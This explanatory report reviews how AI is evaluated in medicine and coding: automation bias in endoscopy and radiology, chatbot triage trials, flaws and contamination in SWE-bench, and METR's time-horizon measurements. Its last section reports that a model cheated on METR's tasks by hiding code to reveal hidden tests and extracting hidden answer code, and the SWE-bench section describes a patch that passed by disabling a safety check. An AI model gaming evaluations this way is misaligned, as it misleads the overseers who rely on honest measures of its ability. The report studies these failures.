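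The last column of the table is another reason for doubt. Even with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. This second drop could be due to chance, but a change in the patients would explain both drops. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI made the endoscopists worse at working without it. If so, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI exaggerate its benefit. Here, for example, comparing only the two later columns would suggest that AI had raised detection by about three points.

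Even if AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change that quickly, though they say this to rule out other causes. A change in attention is perhaps more likely. Endoscopists used to marks on the screen may have searched less actively without them.

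Loss of skill and automation bias are separate problems. In a 2025 letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues describe automation bias as a failure of judgement at the moment of decision. Over a longer period, clinicians may also practise a task less because a tool does it for them. Van de Sande and colleagues call this skill reallocation and argue that it isn't always harmful, since an endoscopist could use the freed attention to inspect parts of the bowel that are hard to see. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment followed wrong suggestions after only ten correct ones, too few for them to have lost any skill. Regular practice without AI might preserve an endoscopist's skill, but it wouldn't necessarily stop her from accepting a wrong suggestion from the software.

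A longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found that endoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. It followed endoscopists at one centre for three years, during which half the rooms had AI software, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas from the start got better at finding them without AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software.

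*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths, so that they miss serious ones. This is possible, but it would mean that experienced doctors using the software overlooked more than half the cancers they would otherwise have found. It seems more likely that patients with more serious disease went to rooms without AI, for reasons that the matching did not account for.

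Neither study assigned patients at random, and both results could be correct for the hospitals studied. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to their critics that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

### Testing the remedies

Dratsch proposes several ways to reduce automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Systems could show the probability of each output, and users could learn how the system reaches its answers. Hospitals could also make sure that users feel accountable for their own decisions.

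Showing doctors how far to trust each answer is the remedy with the best evidence so far. Qazi's group tested it in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians had training in AI and could consult a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. There were again six cases, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

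The traffic light showed the average of ratings from three language models of different families, so it worked more like a second opinion than a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. Other models have a good chance of catching an error that researchers planted in ChatGPT's answer, because they did not make it, but they may be less likely to catch a natural error if they tend to make the same one. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which one helped. Still, the result is promising, and a hospital could add such a signal without changing the model.

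A simpler measure is a general warning that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of made-up tissue samples, so they had no medical knowledge to check the AI against. The results may not apply to doctors, who have such knowledge but less time.

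The case for explanations is weaker. A common type highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. Sánchez objects that many programs calculate such explanations only after the prediction, that the explanations do not reproduce the model's actual computation, and that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A convincing explanation may therefore increase a doctor's trust in a wrong answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

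An explanation probably helps most when the doctor can check it quickly. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has improved the detection of adenomas and breast cancers but not the diagnosis of complex written cases. An endoscopist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this idea directly. Quick checking also doesn't help when the software fails to mark a cancer, as with those missed in the eye-tracking study, because the doctor has no mark to check.

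Another proposal is to have doctors decide before they see the advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* tested this with 48 physicians using an AI system that became less reliable during the experiment. Half judged each case before seeing the system's recommendation, and half saw the recommendation first. Afterwards, only three physicians in each group reported noticing the decline. When asked specifically about changes in the system, 8 of the 24 who had decided first said they had noticed it, compared with 10 of the 24 who had seen the recommendation first. Average trust in the system fell slightly in both groups, so the physicians may have sensed a problem, but deciding first did not help them identify it.

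Doctors who decide first can still defer to the tool afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was this greater trust in the AI.

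Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the software off. Recording a doctor's judgement before she sees the advice would also help with monitoring, even if it does not prevent automation bias. Once the hospital knows the true diagnoses, it could count how many errors its doctors corrected with the tool's help and how many correct judgements they gave up after seeing its advice. Counting how often doctors overrule the tool is not enough, because that does not separate good advice from bad.

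## Medical chatbots, from exam scores to advice for the public

A doctor can check a language model's doubtful suggestion against her training, but most people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms cannot. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people consult ChatGPT for health information every day (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). Much of the optimism about such advice comes from the models' scores on medical exams, where each question already contains the relevant facts.

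### What exam questions measure

Many tests of medical language models use multiple-choice questions like those medical students answer. In an invented example, a four-year-old girl has a barking cough and makes a harsh noise when she breathes in. The question comes with an X-ray of her neck, and the options are asthma, croup, pneumonia and an inhaled peanut. The correct answer is croup.

Language models do well on medical exam questions, but Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the results don't indicate how the models will perform in practice. She says in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that exam results don't indicate this even for real doctors. The article also cites a review that found that only 5% of studies of medical language models used real patient data. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks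 Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance dropped by up to 15% when Hager and colleagues gave models cases from real hospital records.

A model might also answer exam questions correctly without much medical reasoning. Researchers test for this by altering the questions. In 2025, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". If the correct answer had been croup, for example, the model would now have to reject every diagnosis listed, such as asthma and pneumonia. A model that has only learned to match "barking cough" with "croup" may pick one of these wrong diagnoses instead.

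A model may score lower on the altered questions because they are harder, so a lower score does not prove that it was matching patterns. Rejecting three diagnoses takes more knowledge than recognising one, and an inhaled peanut can also cause noisy breathing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving both versions of the questions to doctors. If the doctors' score fell from 90% to 80% and the model's from 90% to 60%, greater difficulty would probably explain only part of the model's drop.

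*The Illusion of Readiness*, another study from 2025, removed images from questions or changed the questions' format. A score that stays high without the images can be a warning sign. A model that still answers "croup" without the X-ray may be reasonably relying on the cough, which alone suggests croup, but then its correct answer was never evidence that it could read an X-ray. Changing the order of the options is a cleaner test, because it doesn't make the question harder for anyone who knows the answer.

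### People using chatbots in the Oxford trial

A model's medical knowledge helps people only if they can get it out of the model. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether they can, with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Each participant was given one and asked to name the likely condition and choose what to do next, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance.

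According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, some participants used one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any method they normally used at home, mostly an internet search.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in about 56% of cases, compared with 44% for the participants. These participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

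The models usually identified the condition correctly, so most of the participants' failures to identify it arose in their exchanges with the model. Better communication alone would not have fixed the errors in choosing a course of action, because even a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have chosen wrongly in more than two cases out of five.

Raman and colleagues reanalysed the trial's data to find out where the accuracy in naming conditions was lost.

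| Basis for the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model, given the doctors' full description | 95% |
| Model, given a single message in a participant's words | 83% |
| Model, in a conversation with a participant | 64% |
| Participant, after the conversation | 34% |

Performance fell by 12 percentage points when participants used their own wording, by another 19 when they had a conversation with the model, and by another 30 between the model's answer and the participant's. The sizes of the first two drops depend on the order in which the team changed the conditions, so the split between them is rough.

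Participants often left out important details. User error of this kind seemed to explain about half of the mistakes, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones.

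In another scenario, the patient had a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache and the other two symptoms, and it suggested a migraine or tension headache, rest and painkillers. A second participant wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. Bean said that very small words make very big differences. A sudden start does make a bleed on the brain more likely, so there was some reason for the answers to differ. GPT-4o's more serious fault was not asking the first participant how the headache had begun.

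Doctors learn to ask such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 cases after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history. Exam questions don't test this information-gathering because the question writer has already supplied the relevant details.

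The largest drop in accuracy came after the model had answered. If the model was right in 64 of 100 conversations and the participants in only 34, at least 30 participants missed a correct answer the model had given them. Bean and colleagues found that the models often mixed good and bad information, and that participants struggled to tell the two apart. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller experiment. Five physicians saw clear differences between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

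The trial used invented patients. People with real symptoms may describe them better, be more frightened, or try harder. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told Riddle that advice from these tools is substantially better than nothing. The trial did not test that claim, because its control group could use the internet. Its results suggest that people who can already search online would have gained little from the chatbots of 2024.

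### Newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the model in the trial was no longer in use and that current models answer health questions much better. According to OpenAI's data, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions could reduce the losses from missing details, but they might not help people recognise the right answer.

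Most tests of newer models still use written cases instead of real users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A small test in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) had more favourable results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies among ten simulated cases, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. With only five emergencies, that difference could easily be chance.

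*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and stated high confidence each time. They also stated high confidence in 95.6% of all the answers that came with a confidence rating, so users could not have spotted the errors from the stated confidence.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with real users. In the Google Health app, 802 American adults held 866 conversations to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that followed a set procedure: it gathered background, helped the user choose questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Others used a chatbot built on the same language model with minimal instructions. Users preferred the structured chatbot,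 and so did clinicians who did not know which version they were rating.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's instructions matter as well as its model. But the users were preparing to see a doctor, who could correct a mistake, whereas Bean's participants had to decide whether to see one. The study also did not measure whether the appointments went better or the users' health improved.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

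OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms.

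ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case. Three physicians had already decided which levels were correct, and in half of the cases they accepted only one. The table shows the results for those cases.

| Correct advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
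| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. News reports often gave 52% as the share of emergencies it missed, but the 64 responses came from only two scenarios, each in two versions. It underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32.

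Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the main test would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss emergencies in actual use, because the researchers did not choose the scenarios to match the emergencies users have. The results suggest that it had more trouble with worsening conditions than with emergencies that were already obvious.

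Comments from friends and relatives had a smaller effect than the study's summary suggests. In cases where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, these comments raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3% to 13%. Only about half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all recommendations made after a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

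The findings on suicide are more troubling. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs users to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms and history. It appeared in none when the team added normal laboratory results, even though such results do not make a suicidal person safer. Across 14 versions of seven such cases, the banner appeared for only four.

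OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the product is meant for conversations in which users can answer follow-up questions, and that it was still available only to a limited number of people. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI has also said the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. This is a weak defence, since people with an emergency may use the product anyway. The objection about follow-up questions is stronger, because the test's instructions forbade them.

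### How the answer format changes the error rate

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked how much the form of the test affected the results. They gave six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the 60 cases in the version with a white male patient and no comments from friends. They used the original wording or rewrote it as a patient might, and asked for either one of the four letters or a free answer. Two of the six models then converted every free answer, including their own, to a letter.

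| Wording and answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84% | 21% |

The overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of emergencies rated too low varied threefold. The free-text answers often gave conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones at once, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or he could not measure them. The scoring instructions counted only the main recommendation, so this advice was often scored as "within 24 to 48 hours", which was an error. When the same patient's message required the models to answer with a letter, all six chose the emergency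 department every time.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment with their own scenarios. Three of five models underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack in at least 19 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but always recommended emergency care in free answers. The team first concluded that natural conversation improves performance, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment. Requiring a letter can therefore make a model look either better or worse than allowing free answers does.

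This weakens the 52% figure as a general measure of language models, but it does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. The team could not test the product, which was unavailable in Australia. It also compared new answers in each format, so some of the advice itself may have changed. The models did badly in every format on the asthma case without test results. The physician who audited the answers did not think that this patient necessarily needed the emergency department, so part of the dispute is among doctors. The criticism does not apply to the finding about the banner for suicidal patients, which did not depend on converting an answer to a letter.

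Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a plan with conditions a defensible first reply, and the physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers safe. But the patient has to understand the plan and carry it out. In the Oxford trial, participants often failed to use a correct diagnosis the model had given them. Someone who remembers "see a doctor today" but forgets the part about ketones could still get care too late.

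### Conversations and simulated patients

Some newer benchmarks move away from exam questions. OpenAI's HealthBench, which it developed alongside ChatGPT Health, scores a model's replies in health conversations, including emergencies. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a method that collects mistakes models made in conversations and turns each into a separate test case that medical experts can check. The method reproduced 253 of 707 mistakes in medical knowledge, or 36%. Many of the others may have depended on earlier parts of the conversation, in which case a single-question test would miss them.

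Another approach is to have a language model play the patient. This is cheap, and a developer can repeat it after every update. But a simulated patient may describe its symptoms more completely and read the replies more carefully than a worried person would. Bean and colleagues found that models that did well in standard tests without human users faltered with the study's participants.

Raman and colleagues estimate that about half of the drop in the Oxford trial came from the wording and the conversation, which a more realistic benchmark could in principle reproduce. They attribute the other half to what people did with the answers, and measuring that requires experiments with people. A language model could imitate those decisions, but a developer would not know whether it did so accurately without first observing real users.

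Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose fixed scripts instead, in which the patient's answers to likely questions are written in advance. This would test every model on the same patient and show whether it asks how a headache began, but not whether the patient then goes to hospital.

Expert ratings cannot replace that information either. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings of the conversations and the users' own. Raman and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study by Abaluck and colleagues. Health workers in that study preferred the notes they had written with a language model's help but became no better at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

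## SWE-bench and what a high score on it shows

The exam questions used to test medical chatbots already contain the facts a model needs. Early tests of code-writing models had a similar weakness, because most consisted of self-contained problems that could be solved in a few lines of code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from faults that people had found in real programs. The Decoder, a news site, reports that AI companies regularly cite their models' scores on it to show what the models can do.

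### How a task is made

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users who find a fault in a program describe it in a post called an issue. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and dropped every task in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

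The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, on average about 3,000 files. It does not receive the tests or the developers' solution. It produces a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Usernames are supposed to contain only letters, digits and a few symbols, but Django also accepted names that ended with a line break. The cause was the dollar sign in the pattern that usernames must match, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of a text and also the position just before a final line break. The developers replaced it with `\Z`, which matches only the very end, in the two places where the pattern occurred.

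A model must find these two lines among thousands of files and account for the difference between the two symbols. A suitable test would check that Django rejects the name "anna" followed by a line break, which would fail on the old code and pass on the new. Other tests would check that Django still accepts ordinary names. A patch can pass all of these tests even if its code is very different from the developers' patch.

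### From 2% to 97%

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote a patch from them rather than working as an agent. When the researchers gave it exactly the files the developers had changed, it still solved only 4.8%.

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Software developers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three reviewing each task, and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Most later scores refer to this subset. An agent that used GPT-4 scored 22.4% on it, according to *SWE-Bench+* (2024). In February 2026 OpenAI put the best score at 80.9%. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% in *SWE-bench Verified*, a ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI. The company has stopped adding new models to the ranking because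 the scores are now so close to the maximum.

Part of the rise from 1.96% to 97.0% comes from the change of task set and from better software around the models. Vals AI limits the effect of that software by giving nearly every model the same simple set-up, in which the model can only type commands. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 69.0% in Vals AI's test, so better models seem to account for most of the gain since then. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with Vals AI's simple set-up but 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, so two companies' scores are hard to compare if each used its own set-up.

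### Tests that accept wrong patches

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three coding tools to find out how often a wrong patch passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified had accepted all 877 patches, and the tools' scores ranged from 53.0% to 62.2%.

They began with a flaw in the benchmark's procedure. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When the team ran all of the project's tests, 68 of the accepted patches (7.8%) failed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes a user's session data, so that an existing function could no longer decode the result. Django had a test for that function, but the benchmark did not run it.

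The team then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each accepted patch and the developers' patch. They kept a test only if it gave different results for the two patches, and they ran it 20 times on each to exclude tests that fail at random. They found that 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patch.

One example comes from SymPy, a program for algebra. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. Users can also tell it to leave expressions unevaluated, and in that mode it wrongly refused ordinary points too. The function that finds a number's imaginary part was returning something that Python always treats as true. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

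```python
# Before: refuses every point while evaluation is off
if imaginary_part(x) or imaginary_part(y):
    raise ValueError

# The tool's patch: skips the check while evaluation is off
if evaluate and (imaginary_part(x) or imaginary_part(y)):
    raise ValueError

# The developers' patch: checks that the part is really not zero
if is_nonzero(imaginary_part(x)) or is_nonzero(imaginary_part(y)):
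    raise ValueError
```

| Point, with evaluation off | Before | Tool's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Refused (wrong) | Accepted | Accepted |
| (i, 1), where i is the square root of −1 | Refused | Accepted (wrong) | Refused |

The tool's patch removed the symptom described in the issue by switching off a safety check. It passed because the benchmark's tests did not include the case in the last row.

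A patch that behaves differently from the developers' can still be correct, since there may be several good ways to handle an unusual input. So Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 fixed the issue but broke something else.

From this sample, the team estimates that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, and that accepting them raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the share would be more than a quarter.

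*SWE-Bench+* found a larger effect for the older GPT-4 agent, whose score on the Verified set fell from 22.4% to 10.0% without the suspicious fixes. About 12.5% of its accepted fixes were wrong and 9.8% were incomplete. But the study mainly concerned leaked solutions, where the task's text gives away the answer, so weak tests explain only part of the drop.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

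- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the model had no way to know. The tests for one task from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors, import a function by the name `get_annotation`. The issue does not mention this name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the description covers only one of them.
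- The other 7 tasks had various other problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them, and a test that rejects correct solutions is one reason a model might fail. If none of the other 362 tasks had such flaws, the rate for the full benchmark would be 82 in 500, or about 16%. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

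An audit of failures mostly finds tests that are too strict, while a study of accepted patches, like that of Wang and colleagues, finds tests that are too weak. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, because the first lowers scores and the second raises them. Suppose a model writes correct patches for 80 of 100 tasks. If the tests reject 8 of these and accept 5 of the 20 wrong ones, its score is 80 − 8 + 5, or 77, which is close to the correct 80 even though 13 patches got the wrong result.

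OpenAI considered the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. Newer models may be better at predicting what a project's developers would have done, and they may also have memorized the developers' actual solutions.

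OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the Verified set and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. When the benchmark launched, the best model, GPT-5, solved 23.3%. Eight months later, the best score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited those public tasks too, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision and labelled 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers separately reviewed the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

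The 30% figure, unlike the 59.4%, is an estimate for the whole public set, though the reviewers could not find flaws in tasks that the filter had missed. It includes tasks with weak tests, which the engineers saw as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Because a model can pass a task with weak tests, it can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken. If 30% are broken, the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of them, since it failed fewer than 20% of all tasks.

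OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because its own models compete on these benchmarks. But the tasks it uses as examples are public, so others can check them, and the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice. Morph, a software company, reports that Scale released a corrected public set of 642 tasks on September 22, 2026.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination is a particular risk for SWE-bench because the developers' fixes are public. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in up to 15 rounds for each task. GPT-5 was given the developers' fix and could change its approach when a question failed. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

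All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the old pattern, the new one and the correct line numbers. A model that can reproduce the fix from memory does not need to work out why the dollar sign is wrong.

Memory can also help a model pass an unfair test. One Django task requires a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The task was one of 31 the model solved that OpenAI had thought almost impossible.

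This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how many points remembering them added to the models' scores. One way to estimate that is to compare scores on old and new tasks. Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that most models did about as well on issues resolved before that year as on later ones. But the models then solved so few tasks that the comparison could not show much.

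*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a benchmark that adds new tasks continually. The best system solved 19.25% of them, and the same systems scored much higher on the original benchmark. The new tasks may have been harder. However, the best system did better on new tasks from SWE-bench's 12 projects (22.96%) than on tasks from other projects (18.89%), even though the other projects were smaller and generally simpler. This four-point gap could mean that models, or the tools around them, had become too closely adapted to the familiar projects, but it could also be chance.

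An agent can sometimes find the answer during the test. Programmers keep a history of every change to a project, and if the agent's copy includes changes made after the issue, it can look up the fix. To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes any history after the issue and cuts off the agent's internet access.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

Functional tests do not usually check whether a patch is secure or easy to maintain, but a project's maintainers may reject it for either reason. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to judge patches as they would in their normal work. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches.

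The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, without knowing which patches were written by humans. They would have merged 68% of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. So maintainers disagree with one another, or their standards change, and they would probably reject some patches even from a perfect model.

METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

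The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke other parts of the program.
- It did not properly resolve the issue.

GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did. Poor style may be quick to fix, but a patch that does not resolve the issue is a failure that tests should detect.

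The comparison with human developers is unequal. A developer usually revises a pull request after comments from the maintainers, while each model had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But it also made the standard easier by asking the maintainers to ignore that the models had not written their own tests. The maintainers also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

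The maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of them. This small sample suggests that most of these older models' failures came from wrong patches rather than overly strict tests. OpenAI found so many flawed tests partly because it looked at tasks that a stronger model kept failing.

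METR suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed programmers down in its earlier study. But the newest model in the newer study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which scored 70.0% in Vals AI's ranking, so the finding that half of the patches were unacceptable may not hold for a model that scores 97%. The code quality of Anthropic's models had already improved between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

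### Three estimates for one model

The rule for counting successes can matter more than any flaw in the tasks. METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

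| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester leaves out the attempts where it cheated. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate reaches 50%, so it is less than a day under the first rule, more than a day under the second and exactly a day under the third.

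When METR excluded the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Estimates far beyond a day also require extrapolating to tasks longer than any in the test. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on the general trend and the model's other scores, which OpenAI had supplied, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

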